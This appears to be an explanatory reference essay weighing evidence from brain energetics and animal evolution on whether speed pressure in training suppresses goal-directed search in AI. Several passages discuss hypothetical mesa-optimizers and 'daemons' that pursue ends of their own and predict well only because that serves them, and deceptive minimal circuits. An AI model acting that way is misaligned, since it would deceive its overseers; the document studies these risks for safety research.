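# Resource-rational cognition in humans and animals as evidence about speed pressure on AI

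## Speed pressure, learned search and the argument from brains

Resource rationality is the idea that a mind should make the best use of its limited time and computation. Cognitive scientists use it to explain why people and animals rely so heavily on habit and first impressions, and why they sometimes stop to work a problem out. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act on the aims their designers intended, ask a similar question about AI training. They expect that favouring programs that compute little will produce bundles of learned rules that are quick to run, and few programs that search for ways to reach a goal. They would welcome this, because a program that searches may find a way that nobody foresaw. Brains are a test case for this expectation, because they use a lot of energy and limit how much they think, yet some of them still plan.

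Goal-directed search means choosing an action by generating options, predicting their outcomes and comparing those outcomes against a goal. A driver does this when she finds the usual bridge closed, thinks of two other ways across the river and takes the one that should get her to work on time. A heuristic is a rule, such as "join the shortest queue", that gives a good enough answer with little computation and without comparing outcomes.

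A base optimizer is the process that selects a mind or a program, such as a shepherd breeding sheepdogs over many generations by keeping the litters of the dogs that herd best. A mesa-optimizer is a product of such selection that itself searches for actions that serve an objective. One of the shepherd's dogs is a mesa-optimizer if it meets a blocked gate and works out another way to get the flock into the pen, but it is running a heuristic if it only crouches and stares because its ancestors did.

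Speed pressure is any influence in training or evolution that favours minds or programs that compute less. A restaurant that keeps only cooks who can plate a dish in ten minutes exerts speed pressure, and will probably end up with cooks who know the menu by heart.

### Where the optimization happens

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) is the founding paper on when training produces search. In machine learning, the base optimizer is usually gradient descent, which adjusts a neural network's numerical parameters in small steps to reduce its errors. Hubinger and his co-authors asked when such a procedure would settle on a network that is itself an optimizer, for which they coined the word "mesa-optimizer".

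"Risks from Learned Optimization" (Hubinger et al., 2019) calls a system an optimizer only if it searches internally through a space of possibilities (outputs, plans, strategies) for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Behaviour alone does not make a system an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but runs no search, although its designer did. Similarly, gradient descent optimizes an image classifier to make few mistakes, but the classifier need not optimize anything.

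The definition is less precise than it looks. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Hubinger called optimization "notoriously difficult to define" before giving the same mechanistic account. A later essay, *Searching for Search* (2022), argues that researchers can point to clear cases of search but have no good account of what else counts as a search algorithm or of which algorithms neural networks learn.

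The 2019 argument starts from optimization power, which its proponents measure in bits. One bit is enough to halve a space of candidate policies, where a policy is a way of choosing actions. Guaranteeing some level of performance requires halving the space a certain number of times. The base optimizer can do this during training by choosing a finely tuned program, or the program can do it at run time by choosing finely tuned actions.

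In 2019, developers spent far more computation on training many of their models than on running them. Hubinger and colleagues took this as a reason to expect most of the work to happen in training, leaving a network of tuned heuristics. Simple rules play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so a network trained on that game doesn't need to learn to search. The best programs for chess, Go and shogi, however, used a tree search, which looks ahead through possible sequences of moves, guided by learned heuristics. Programmers had written that search by hand, but Hubinger and colleagues thought that a network trained to play chess well without it would plausibly have to learn something similar.

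Their explanation is the diversity of situations a program may meet. A base optimizer has to find heuristics that work in all of them, whereas a program that searches needs to find only the best action for its current situation. Search can also be more compact. A general method for solving mazes takes fewer bits to write down than the list of turns through one long, complicated maze. A base optimizer that favours short descriptions might therefore find a program that can solve any maze, even if training contained only one.

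Hubinger and colleagues hypothesize, without testing it experimentally, that penalties on running time should disfavour mesa-optimizers, while penalties on description length should favour them. A mesa-optimizer can be seen as a program to which the base optimizer has delegated work, so penalizing running time gives the base optimizer a reason to "do more precomputation itself" and store the results as heuristics. Hubinger and colleagues add that memory weakens the running-time penalty, because a program that can save intermediate results and return to them has more time to finish a long computation.

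### A toy model, and a price on thinking

A simple algebraic model can express how diverse environments favor learned search. Suppose an environment has N different instances, each requiring a completely distinct policy. The base optimizer has P bits of optimization power, roughly proportional to the number of training steps. The learned program applies x bits of search each time it meets an instance. Producing a program capable of x bits of search uses f(x) of the P bits.

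The remainder, P − f(x), goes into tuning heuristics. Since no two instances share a policy, the remainder has to stretch over all N of them, and each gets (P − f(x))/N. Run-time search needs no such sharing, because the program points all x bits at the instance it faces. The base optimizer then settles on the x that gives each instance the most:

x* = argmax [ (P − f(x))/N + x ], subject to P − f(x) ≥ 0

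"Argmax" means the value of x that makes the expression in brackets largest. The constraint is that training cannot use more resources than it has.

Hubinger and colleagues do not specify f. As an example, let f(x) = x², so that each further bit of search takes more of the training budget to build than the one before, and let P = 1000. The expression peaks where its slope, 1 − 2x/N, is zero, which gives x* = N/2. However, x cannot exceed the square root of 1000, about 31.6, because at that point the ability to search has used the whole training budget, leaving none for heuristics.

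| Instances (N) | Best amount of search (x*) | Bits per instance with that search | Bits per instance with heuristics alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 500.5 | 500 |
| 20 | 10 | 55 | 50 |
| 60 | 30 | 31.7 | 16.7 |
| 100 | 31.6 (the ceiling) | 31.6 | 10 |

Search is hardly worth having with two instances, but with a hundred it more than triples what each instance receives. The assumptions are strong, and Hubinger and colleagues list several of them. N depends on how finely one divides up an environment. The result also requires that f(x) not grow with N, which they defend by arguing that search is a general method that looks much the same everywhere. A real program also has limited computing power at run time, which sets a second limit on x.

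Nothing in the formula charges for running time, although the penalty on running time is what matters for speed pressure. The extension that follows is this reference's own and forms no part of the 2019 paper. Let each bit of run-time search carry a price L, in the same units as performance. The expression becomes (P − x²)/N + x − Lx, and its peak moves to

x* = N(1 − L)/2

with x* = 0 for any price of 1 or more, and the same ceiling as before. With N = 20, the best amount of search is 10 when running time is free. It falls to 5 at L = 0.5 and vanishes only at L = 1, where a bit of search costs as much as it is worth. Diversity makes up for the price: at L = 0.5, raising N from 20 to 40 brings x* back to 10.

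The smooth decline depends heavily on the choice of x², which means that a small amount of search needs almost no machinery. Suppose a program needs 64 bits of machinery before it can search at all, so that f(x) = 64 + x² for any x above zero. With N = 20, the best amount of search falls from 10 to 8 as L rises to 0.2, then drops to zero because the benefit of searching no longer outweighs the machinery it requires. With N = 40, the drop comes at L = 0.6. A modest speed pressure can therefore remove search altogether when a program needs a lot of machinery to search at all.

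Hubinger and colleagues raise a related worry, which they call reachability. Gradient descent proceeds by small improvements, but a search algorithm may bring no improvement until a large part of it is in place. In both cases, what happens to search under speed pressure depends separately on how much computation each step of thinking takes and on what it takes to have the machinery for search at all.

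### The speed prior

Alignment researchers usually discuss speed pressure as a speed prior, a bias toward selecting programs with shorter running times. Colognese (2022), in *Deception?! I ain't got time for that!*, distinguishes a prior that caps the computation available to a program on any input from one that penalizes the average computation it uses over the training inputs. A program can do unnecessary computation on easy inputs without penalty if it stays below the cap, but an average-case prior penalizes every step.

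Speed can be measured in more than one way. *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022*, a review of this literature, lists the number of steps a Turing machine (a simple abstract computer) takes, on average or in the worst case, and the size or depth of a circuit. Size is the total number of logic gates, and depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. A wide, shallow network could therefore be fast by depth and slow by size.

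Interest in the idea goes back at least to Christiano's *Open question: are minimal circuits daemon-free?* (2018). "Daemon" was an earlier word for a learned program that pursues ends of its own and predicts well only because that serves them. Christiano suspected that "the fastest way to solve any particular problem doesn't involve daemons". He argued that if a program has to work out that it should predict well, a smaller program could skip that reasoning and just predict well. He presented the question as an open problem and thought it had little direct bearing on practice, because nearly all realistic training also favours simple programs. A year later Hubinger and colleagues proposed a broader conjecture, which they called speculative, that neither the smallest nor the shallowest circuit that solves a problem can be a mesa-optimizer.

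Within months, Hubinger was arguing against relying on time penalties. *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (Hubinger, 2019) gives a counterexample using tasks of the form "classify this image, given this training data". For a few such tasks, the fastest program is a lookup table, a stored list of inputs with their answers. The table grows with every task added, while a program that learns from the supplied data takes about the same time for each task. Past some number of tasks, the learning program is faster. Learning from data is itself a search through possible models, so even a strict preference for the smallest circuit would then select a program that searches, and the model it finds need not be fast.

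A commenter on that post objected that people use machine learning on images because nobody can write the direct program, but such a program would be faster, and a strict speed prior would pick it. Hubinger replied with the example of finding the lowest point of an arbitrary convex (bowl-shaped) function. He said he would be surprised if anything beat gradient descent when there were enough such functions to handle, and that looking up the answer in an enormous table could itself be slow. The commenter agreed that a plain table fails when the inputs are unlimited, but still expected a combination of very good heuristics to be fastest.

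This disagreement is close to the one over N in the toy model. If training can anticipate the situations a program will face, speed pressure replaces search with its stored results. Otherwise, the program will face situations for which it has no stored result. The algebra leaves out the commenter's middle case, in which a heuristic is good enough to handle situations that training never contained.

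The disagreement also comes partly from treating search and storage as alternatives, when programs can combine them. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022) describes search as trading a longer running time for a shorter description. A bare tree search takes few bits to write down but must examine a huge number of moves. With a learned sense of which moves look promising, the search examines far fewer, but the learned part takes up space and requires a lot of training.

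The same essay explains why speed pressure arises even when nobody intends it. Developers have a finite budget, so if they double the number of thinking steps in each training episode, they can run only half as many episodes. Memory weakens the pressure, because a program that keeps information from one episode to the next can work something out once and reuse the result instead of working it out again each time.

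The strength of speed pressure in recent systems is disputed. DeepSeek-R1-Zero is a reasoning model, a language model trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* contains one author's untested guess that speed penalties do not matter for models like it, because their training leaves plenty of slack. If it is right, L is close to zero for such models, and speed pressure is unlikely to suppress search in them.

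### The argument from brains

The arguments so far are theoretical and concern programs. Brains are a case where selection under tight resource limits has already happened, and alignment researchers often appeal to them, usually in a sentence or two. The full argument, as reconstructed here from those short appeals, has five premises.

1. Brains are under strong pressure to save computation.
2. That pressure falls on thinking itself.
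3. Brains search toward goals anyway.
4. Search persists because it pays where cached answers fail. (Caching is storing the result of past computation so that it can serve again without a repeat of the work.)
5. AI training resembles evolution and learning in the respects that matter.

Therefore, compute limits alone do not keep trained AI from goal-directed search.

The conclusion is only that scarcity is not sufficient to prevent search. It does not establish how likely a particular network is to search, and someone could accept it and still think that a heavy enough speed penalty on a narrow enough task would prevent search.

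Hubinger and colleagues made the core of this argument in 2019. In their account, plants carry out heuristics that evolution selected in advance, which have to be simple because evolution spreads its optimization power over a very wide range of circumstances. Animals with nervous systems can do some of the optimizing themselves, using information from their surroundings. Humans do so much of it that they can act well in environments their ancestors never met, and can do things that are new in evolutionary terms, such as building computers. This corresponds to the toy model with a large N. The comparison provides little evidence about speed pressure, however, because it explains why search is useful but not how much time or computation it takes. Hubinger and colleagues also warn that they do not expect the analogy to survive intense scrutiny, and call it "an evocative analogy (and, to some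 extent, an existence proof)".

Millidge (2022), in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, comes closer to the full argument because he considers how much computation is required. Direct optimization computes an answer to the current situation, as a chess program does when it looks ahead. Amortized optimization learns a mapping from situations to answers, which takes a lot of computation to learn but little to use. He interprets research on people as showing that they do both. On familiar tasks, when distracted or under heavy mental load, they respond almost entirely from what they have learned. They plan when they face a hard new problem and have energy to spare. Millidge thinks this mixture makes sense for any agent with limited computation. He expects artificial general intelligence, meaning AI as broadly capable as a person, to be a mixture too, with the amortized part dominant,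 though he says he is highly uncertain.

He accepted most of the premises but still hesitated over the conclusion. He also thought powerful internal search was quite hard to implement in the networks of the time, which pass each input through a fixed number of layers with no loops. Unlike a brain, such a network cannot take longer over a hard question within a single pass. He allowed that search might instead form across several passes if a model can write notes to itself, or that better architectures might remove the obstacle.

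The difference between the first two premises matters. An organ can be costly to grow and maintain yet add almost no further cost when its owner thinks hard. Selection would then favour smaller brains, without particularly favouring less thought in the brains that remain. In the toy model, f would be large and L small, and the survival of planning in brains would be weak evidence about whether search survives a penalty on each step of computation. The argument needs evidence that the marginal cost of thinking, the cost of one more step or episode of it, is high enough to matter. Candidates for this cost include energy and opportunity cost, the value of whatever else the same time or machinery could have done.

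The dispute over whether brains search is partly about what "search" means. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (Vendrov 2022) defines it as evaluating a number of candidates and returning the best, so a process is more search-like the more candidates it considers. Vendrov therefore hesitates to call human problem-solving very search-like, since a person may consider only a few dozen possibilities directly and rely on abstraction and analogy for the rest. John Wentworth's reply, *What's General-Purpose Search* (johnswentworth 2022), uses a wider definition, under which search is a process that takes in any problem from a broad class and returns a plan that solves it. People are a central example of search in this sense because they achieve so much while considering so few candidates.

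Under the definition given above, comparing a few dozen options by their predicted outcomes counts as goal-directed search. If the third premise relies on this wide definition, the argument does not show that networks will learn to search through thousands of candidates.

*Control as Hybrid Inference* (Tschantz, Millidge and colleagues, 2020) describes an algorithm that combines planning with a learned policy, which maps situations directly to actions. In a small demonstration, the algorithm planned early in learning, when it had little experience, and shifted to the learned policy once it had collected enough data, as one would expect if planning fills gaps in what a system has stored. This illustrates the claim that search helps where cached answers fail. It also suggests that search can be temporary, with the stored policy taking over once the environment stops producing surprises. The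 designers built in both modes, so the result shows that this division of labour can work but not whether training would produce it unaided.

Vendrov's essay is the most direct challenge to the inference from brains to AI. He describes deep learning as choosing the best parameters for a computation of a size fixed in advance, such as 50 sequential steps of 100 million multiplications and additions each, with 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. Under a fixed budget, a network gains nothing by finishing early. But search uses operations that could have gone into running a better policy, so the price L in the extended model becomes an opportunity cost, and nothing keeps it below 1. Where good heuristics are available, the same computation may improve performance more when used for them, and training would then leave search out. Vendrov makes an exception for domains with few regularities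 for heuristics to exploit, such as randomly generated mazes.

Vendrov points out that evolution has to pass the plan for a human brain through the genome, which favors compact designs such as search. Gradient descent sets a network's parameters directly, and he sees no comparable bottleneck there. Hubinger and colleagues had noted the same difference three years earlier. If the bottleneck explains why human brains plan, it is doubtful that AI training resembles evolution in the respects that matter, however much time and effort thinking takes.

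One commenter replied that Vendrov overestimated the bottleneck, that search seems central to what people can do, and that sceptics should give some account of an algorithm that matches human capability without it. Vendrov offered another explanation for human success, the cultural intelligence hypothesis: people prosper because language and imitation let them accumulate knowledge across generations, not because individuals are especially good at search. He suggested AlphaStar as a possible example of capability without search. He described the program as superhuman in a very complex strategic domain and thought it very unlikely to weigh many possibilities before acting. The commenter considered the two explanations compatible and doubted that a bundle of heuristics could build printing presses or steam engines.

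Some alignment researchers draw a stronger conclusion from evolution. They predict a "sharp left turn", in which an optimizer inside an AI system gains abilities much faster than training can instil them, just as human civilization advanced faster than biological evolution. Pope rejects that inference in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. The argument from brains makes no claim about sudden acceleration, so a reader could agree with Pope and keep all five premises.

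Optimists also use the comparison with natural selection. The review *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* records a proposal that the brain's slow serial computation and plentiful local memory amount to a speed prior, and that training AI under a similar prior might therefore produce aims similar to ours. It also gives a rebuttal, that genes and culture shaped human values in so many other ways that a shared preference for speed may do little to make AI's aims similar. The optimists' proposal and the argument from brains both require selection on brains to resemble a speed prior. The resemblance depends partly on how much of the brain's burden on the body comes from thinking and how much from simply having a brain.

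## What a brain costs to build and keep

An adult human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight and uses 20 to 25% of the body's energy at rest. *The economics of brain size evolution in vertebrates* (Heldstab, Isler and colleagues, 2022) puts this at ten times what the brain's weight alone would predict. Leonard, Snodgrass and Robertson give the brain's share as 8 to 10% in other primates and 3 to 5% in other mammals. A person who burns 1,500 kilocalories a day at rest therefore uses 300 to 375 of them on the brain, compared with 120 to 150 for another primate that burns the same total. The share is higher still in young animals, whose brains sometimes use more than half of all the energy they consume.

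The brain uses energy mainly for electrical signalling, and the largest share goes to passing signals across synapses, the junctions between nerve cells. Dunbar (2026), in *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited*, estimates that brain tissue uses about 20 times as much energy as the body's other tissue. According to *Metabolic constraint imposes tradeoff between body size and number of brain neurons*, a brain's energy use rises in direct proportion to its number of neurons.

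An animal cannot cut its brain's energy supply when food runs short, because even a temporary interruption damages the brain. Ketones made from stored fat can meet only about 60 to 70% of the brain's energy needs, and the rest has to come from elsewhere. Much of the energy a brain uses therefore goes to maintaining the machinery for thinking, whether or not the animal uses it.

Growing a brain adds to the fixed cost. In *The brain's bootstrapping problem and its consequences*, van Schaik, Song and colleagues point out that a young animal has to feed a large brain before that brain is good enough to help it find food. They propose that parents solved this problem by feeding their young. They cite a study of 1,176 bird species in which the length of time parents fed their young strongly predicted adult brain size. The usual explanations, social and ecological challenges, explained little additional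 variation.

### Three accounts of who pays

*The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity, digestive efficiency* (Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues, 2015) summarizes the expensive-tissue hypothesis, which Aiello and Wheeler proposed in 1995. The human brain is three times the size of a chimpanzee's, yet the two species use about the same energy per kilogram at rest. Humans also have a much smaller gut, another organ that uses a lot of energy, so Aiello and Wheeler suggested that the energy saved on the gut goes to the brain. A smaller gut can feed a larger brain if the diet improves, for example by including more meat.

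*The Expensive Brain* (Isler and van Schaik, 2009) proposes a broader framework. A species can meet the energy needs of a larger brain by using more energy in total, by using less on something else, or both. The savings could come from movement, growth or reproduction as well as from the gut. In the paper's large sample of mammals, species with relatively large brains had fewer offspring per year. Some carnivores avoided this reduction because other members of the group helped to feed the young.

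Pontzer and colleagues (2016) favour the first of these routes for humans, who they think raised their total energy budget. Heldstab and colleagues report that people use up to 800 kilocalories a day more than other great apes. In the example above, the human brain used roughly 150 to 255 kilocalories more than the brain of another primate with the same resting budget, so an 800-kilocalorie increase could cover the difference several times over. Aiello and Wheeler compared metabolism at rest, while the 800-kilocalorie figure covers the whole day, so it does not contradict the puzzle they started from. But it weakens the inference that some other organ had to shrink. *Metabolic costs of brain size evolution* (Isler and van Schaik, 2006) had already found that mammals with larger brains tend to have higher resting metabolic rates.

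### Comparing species

Navarrete, van Schaik and Isler (2011), in *Energetics and the evolution of human brain size*, compared brain and organ masses in 100 mammal species, including 23 primates. They corrected for fat-free body mass, because fat would otherwise distort the comparison. Guts and other energy-intensive organs were no smaller in species with larger brains, and the researchers concluded that this refuted the expensive-tissue hypothesis.

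Navarrete and colleagues found that mammals with larger brains carried less fat. They interpret large brains and fat as two ways of surviving a famine, since an animal can live off its reserves or use its intelligence to find other food. Fat is heavy to carry, which makes it hard to do both. People have large brains and plenty of fat, and the researchers suggest that this is possible because walking on two legs uses little energy.

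This account is weakest for humans. Live Science's *Costs of 'Expensive' Human Brain Still Up For Debate* reports that the sample contained no humans and that the correlation with fat did not hold well among the primates, perhaps because they were all captive. Jack Baker, an outside researcher, objected that the results therefore did not show primates giving up fat for brains. Aiello praised the data and thought the explanation might combine a smaller gut with several other ways of saving energy.

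Fish give the original hypothesis more support. Tsuboi, Husby and colleagues (2014), in *Comparative support for the expensive tissue hypothesis*, measured 490 cichlids of 54 species from Lake Tanganyika and found that species with longer guts had smaller brains, after allowing for body mass, diet and shared ancestry. But the effect is tiny. Taken at face value, their estimate implies that a gut ten times as long goes with a brain about 3% lighter. Larger-brained species also laid larger eggs and cared for their young for longer.

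Fish may be less able than mammals to meet the energy needs of a larger brain. Their brain tissue uses about as much energy as a mammal's, but their bodies as a whole use less than a tenth as much, so a slight increase in brain size takes a larger share of their total energy.

### Breeding for larger brains

Comparisons between species cannot easily separate cause from coincidence, so Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues changed brain size directly through selective breeding in *Artificial Selection on Relative Brain Size in the Guppy Reveals Costs* (2013). They let pairs of guppies breed, then killed the parents and weighed their brains. They used the offspring of parents with the largest brains for their body length to continue the large-brained lines, and the offspring of those with the smallest to continue the small-brained lines. They ran three lines in each direction so that chance changes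 in one line would not decide the result.

After two generations the large-brained fish had brains 9% larger. Their guts were 8% smaller in females and 20% smaller in males, and they had fewer offspring. In the later growth experiment, large-brained females also grew more slowly during their first ten weeks, but they had caught up by age two. Kotrschal and colleagues found no sign that the fish made up for their smaller guts by eating more or digesting better. With only 12 measurements of digestive efficiency, that test could easily have missed a modest difference.

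The larger brains also brought benefits. In *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat*, Kotrschal, Buechel and colleagues (2015) put 800 guppies in each of six artificial streams and later added a pike cichlid, a guppy predator. Of the large-brained females, 50.2% survived to the end, compared with 43.6% of the small-brained ones. Large-brained males survived no better than small-brained males, possibly because they were more colourful and so easier to see.

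It is less certain whether the survivors were better thinkers. Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) defended their claim that large-brained females learned better in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*, a response to a challenge from Healy and Rowe. *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* describes a test of 96 females from the seventh generation, which found no link between brain size and the way the fish learned when the rewarded choice kept changing. The large-brained lines already had about 12% more neurons by the fifth generation.

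Aiello was wary of extending the guppy result to other animals. In National Geographic's *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains*, she said she would like to see similar work on mammals such as mice. Goncerzewicz, Górkiewicz and colleagues (2022) used mice in *Brain size, gut size and cognitive abilities*, but the mice came from lines bred for metabolic rate rather than brain size. One line had a high resting metabolic rate, another had a low one, and a third had a high maximum rate during exertion. Other mice were bred at random.

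The mice with high resting metabolism had larger guts, livers, hearts and kidneys, but their brains were not significantly larger. They still learned faster than the low-metabolism mice to visit a bottle of sugar water and to avoid a bitter one. In slices of their hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, stimulation strengthened synapses more. This strengthening is one of the main cellular mechanisms of learning. The experiment had only one high-metabolism line and one low-metabolism line, so the two could differ by chance, but the gap in synaptic strengthening was far larger than the team expected from chance.

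The experiment is a limited test of the trade-off because brain size hardly varied. It shows that a mouse's gut can grow without its brain shrinking, but not whether the brain can grow without the gut shrinking. It is more informative about the link between brain size and thought, because these mice learned better with brains of about the same size. Their larger energy budget may have made their neurons more adaptable rather than more numerous.

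### How long a larger brain takes

According to an older hypothesis, a lineage evolves a larger body first and a brain to match only later. Large bodies use less energy per kilogram, which can leave energy for extra brain tissue. In 1999 Deaner and Nunn compared pairs of living primate species and found no such lag. Dunbar reanalysed their pairs with newer, genetic estimates of when the species separated. If brains lag behind bodies, species that separated recently should differ more in body size than in brain size, and in pairs that separated earlier the brain difference should have caught up.

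With the new dates, the predicted trend appeared, although time since separation explained only about 20% of the variation. Dunbar then sorted the pairs into five groups and found much tighter trends within them. These tighter trends are weak evidence, because he sorted the pairs by their distance from a trend line, and groups made this way tend to line up whatever the cause. In two of the groups, brains reached the size expected for the body after about 2 million and 8.6 million years, and then grew beyond it.

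Primates with large brains for their body size tended to eat more fruit, which is richer food than leaves. Dunbar concludes that a better diet made larger brains possible, while the danger of predators made them useful by favouring life in large groups. In his statistical analysis of cause and effect, group size influences brain size, which in turn influences body size. That order is hard to reconcile with his other finding, that bodies changed first.

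Both the energy and what Dunbar calls "considerable neural restructuring" could explain the delay. The need for restructuring resembles the reachability problem that Hubinger and colleagues raised for gradient descent, where a useful mechanism may bring no benefit until much of it is in place.

### Where the cost won

Some lineages evolved smaller brains. Heldstab and colleagues attribute smaller brains in fast-flying bats to the extreme energy demands of flight. Migratory birds have smaller brains than non-migratory ones, and brain size decreases with migration distance. In a comparison of 1,104 mammal species, hibernators had smaller brains for their size than their non-hibernating relatives. Brains also shrank in the extinct cave goats of the Balearic Islands, which could not leave when food ran out.

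*Reconstructing the ups and downs of primate brain evolution* (Montgomery, Capellini and colleagues, 2010) estimates the brain sizes of ancestral primates from 37 living and 23 extinct species. Primate brains generally grew, both in absolute terms and relative to the body, but they shrank along several branches of the family tree.

Other lineages never acquired large brains. Group-living lemurs face social problems similar to those of monkeys but have clearly smaller brains. In the largest mammals, brain size levels off as bodies grow, although one of the researchers who found this pattern says in PsyPost's *Humans are the exception* that it "remains to be seen" whether cost is the reason. Isler and van Schaik, in *How Humans Evolved Large Brains*, suggest that if the benefits of intelligence are widespread, most of the variation among living primates may reflect how well each species can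 avoid the costs. On that view, many small-brained species would benefit from a larger brain but can't sustain one.

These cases matter because our own lineage is a biased sample. Anyone who asks whether large brains are worth building and keeping belongs to a lineage in which they were, since the other lineages produced nobody to ask. Similarly, a historian who learned about sea voyages only from sailors who came home would underrate the danger. In Dunbar's data, the human-chimpanzee pair lies so far from the other primate pairs that it forms its own group.

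One example is enough to show that search can survive in a brain that takes a lot of energy to build and maintain, so the worry about bias does not affect that claim. It does affect any claim about how often search survives. Comparisons across vertebrates reduce the bias because they include lineages distant from ours. They show that brains have tended to grow over evolutionary time, with many exceptions. But brain size may be an imperfect measure of planning, since some insects and spiders may plan with very small brains.

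### Pressure on size and pressure on thought

Natural selection has acted strongly against large brains, though how strongly depends on how an animal lives. In animals that go months without enough food or use most of their energy for flight, it has shrunk brains. In others, a large brain means slower growth, fewer offspring or a need for better food, and a species that can live with these effects may keep a large brain for millions of years. Heldstab and colleagues conclude that intelligence drives the evolution of larger brains mainly where it improves an animal's energy supply, and that otherwise its benefits to survival or reproduction have to be very large.

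This evidence is about tissue, while the first premise of the argument from brains is about computation. The two are connected, since a brain with fewer neurons can do less at any moment. A limit on neurons also looks much like the penalty on circuit size in one version of the speed prior. But a limit on size does not limit the number of steps, because a small brain can reuse its neurons and work on a problem for longer.

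Most of the brain's energy goes to signalling, which continues even when the animal is resting and has no problem to solve, so the brain's high total energy use does not mean that each thought takes much energy. In the toy model, f (the resources needed to build the ability to search) is probably large for brains, but L (the resources needed to use it) is still unknown.

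## How much extra energy thinking uses

A brain uses energy to grow its tissue and to keep it running while its owner does nothing in particular. This is its fixed energy use. Its marginal energy use is the energy that a spell of thinking adds. The second premise of the argument from brains depends on the marginal use, because the brain would use the fixed energy anyway.

### How researchers measure it

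Brain cells run on ATP, a molecule they make mostly from glucose and oxygen. Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think?* explains that measuring ATP directly in a living person's brain is highly invasive, so researchers track glucose and oxygen instead.

Positron emission tomography (PET) tracks glucose use with FDG, a radioactive relative of glucose that cells take up but cannot finish breaking down, so it builds up where they use the most glucose. Jamadar, Behler and colleagues (2025), in *The metabolic costs of cognition*, note that FDG therefore captures only the first steps of glucose use and misses the later steps, which use oxygen and produce most of the ATP. A single injection also gives one average for the whole scan, so researchers usually have to scan people at rest and during a task on different days. In a newer method, researchers infuse FDG continuously and compare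 both states in one session. This requires a model of how the signal would have risen without the task, and Blazey, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Task-evoked deactivations*, warn that errors in this model can produce false decreases of about 5%.

Researchers calculate the brain's oxygen use by multiplying its blood flow by the difference in oxygen content between the blood entering and leaving it. *Where Is the Oxygen?* reports that Seymour Kety used this method in the 1950s and got about 50 millilitres a minute. He also found that the brain used 5.54 molecules of oxygen for each molecule of glucose, although burning glucose completely takes six. Some of the glucose must therefore be used in other ways, so measurements of glucose and oxygen may give different estimates of the brain's energy use.

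Calorimetry measures the whole body's energy use, so it includes any decrease in one organ that offsets an increase in another. But it cannot separate the brain's share from the energy used in sitting upright, fidgeting or feeling nervous.

### About one watt

Jamadar and colleagues conclude that goal-directed tasks raise the brain's glucose consumption by only about 5% above rest. In their review *Brains Are Expensive, but Cognition Is Often Cheap*, Kondrakiewicz and Nawrocka (2025) found few studies that reported a figure for the whole brain, with results ranging from no significant change to a rise of about 10%. Kondrakiewicz and Nawrocka take 5% as the usual upper limit, or about 1% for the whole body.

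The two reviews are not independent. For the 5% limit, Kondrakiewicz and Nawrocka cite a preprint of Jamadar's review and three papers that the brain-imaging researcher Marcus Raichle wrote or co-wrote. Raichle is also one of Blazey's co-authors on a new study. They scanned 22 adults aged 65 to 78 on three days: at rest, while pressing a button whenever a checkerboard appeared, and while silently completing words from their first three letters. Average glucose use rose by 2.6% in the checkerboard task and 8.0% in the word task. The 95% intervals were wide (−7.8 to 13.6% and −2.8 to 19.3%), so neither result rules out zero or a rise well above 5%.

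For a brain that runs on 20 watts, in a body that uses 100 watts at rest, these percentages work out as follows.

| Rise in the brain's energy use | Extra power (watts) | Extra kilocalories per hour | Rise for the whole body |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6% (Blazey and colleagues, checkerboard) | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5% |
| 5% (Jamadar and colleagues) | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1% |
| 8.0% (Blazey and colleagues, word task) | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.6% |
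| 10% (highest figure in Kondrakiewicz and Nawrocka) | 2.0 | 1.7 | 2% |
| 19.3% (top of the interval for the word task) | 3.9 | 3.3 | 3.9% |

If concentrating raises the brain's energy use by 5%, an hour of it uses about as much extra energy as a fifth of a gram of sugar contains. Slow walking roughly doubles the body's energy use, so it uses the same extra energy in about 36 seconds. Blazey's figures may be too low, because the tasks filled only the first half of each hour-long scan, when the brain takes up about two-thirds of the tracer. A rough correction would raise the 8.0% estimate to about 12% and the top of its interval to about 29%, or 5 kilocalories an hour, which is still less than a teaspoon of sugar contains.

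According to Quanta Magazine, 20 days of persistent focus that raises the brain's energy use by 5% can use an extra day's worth of the brain's energy, which could matter to people short of food. That is correct if the focus never stops, but at eight hours a day it would take 60 days to use that much extra energy, about 410 kilocalories.

Of the activities in this evidence, chess is the closest to planning. Kondrakiewicz and Nawrocka cite a laboratory study in which professional players used no significantly more energy during a match than when sitting at rest. A calorimeter could easily miss a 1% change, so the brain may still use slightly more energy during chess. But the result rules out anything like the popular story that grandmasters burn 6,000 kilocalories a day during tournaments. Kondrakiewicz and Nawrocka could not find the story's origin and suspect that somebody extrapolated from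 the players' high heart rates. Surveys of reading, writing and studying give whole-body increases of up to 50%, but they compare people sitting up with people lying in bed. Reading in a chair uses the same energy as just sitting in it, or very slightly more.

Averages over the whole brain can hide strain in one region. *Mental Work Requires Physical Energy* objects that strong visual stimulation measurably lowers glucose in the visual cortex, even though seeing does not feel like work. Kondrakiewicz and Nawrocka accept that a task can raise a region's energy use by as much as 50%. They think lower use in other regions offsets part of this, but Blazey and colleagues found no clear decreases. In the word task, Blazey and colleagues' estimate of glucose use rose in every region, including those where functional MRI, which tracks blood oxygen, showed less activity. They suggest that people with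 a task to do in the scanner are more alert than people without one, though they took no measurements that could test this. If they are right, part of the extra energy goes to alertness rather than to any particular step of thought.

Harder problems add less to the brain's energy use than one might expect. Jamadar and colleagues describe a scanning study in which the link between glucose use and brain networks changed most when people began a task, and changed little more when the task got harder. Energy use does rise with difficulty, but one more step of thinking may take much less extra energy than starting to think.

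### Why rest is expensive

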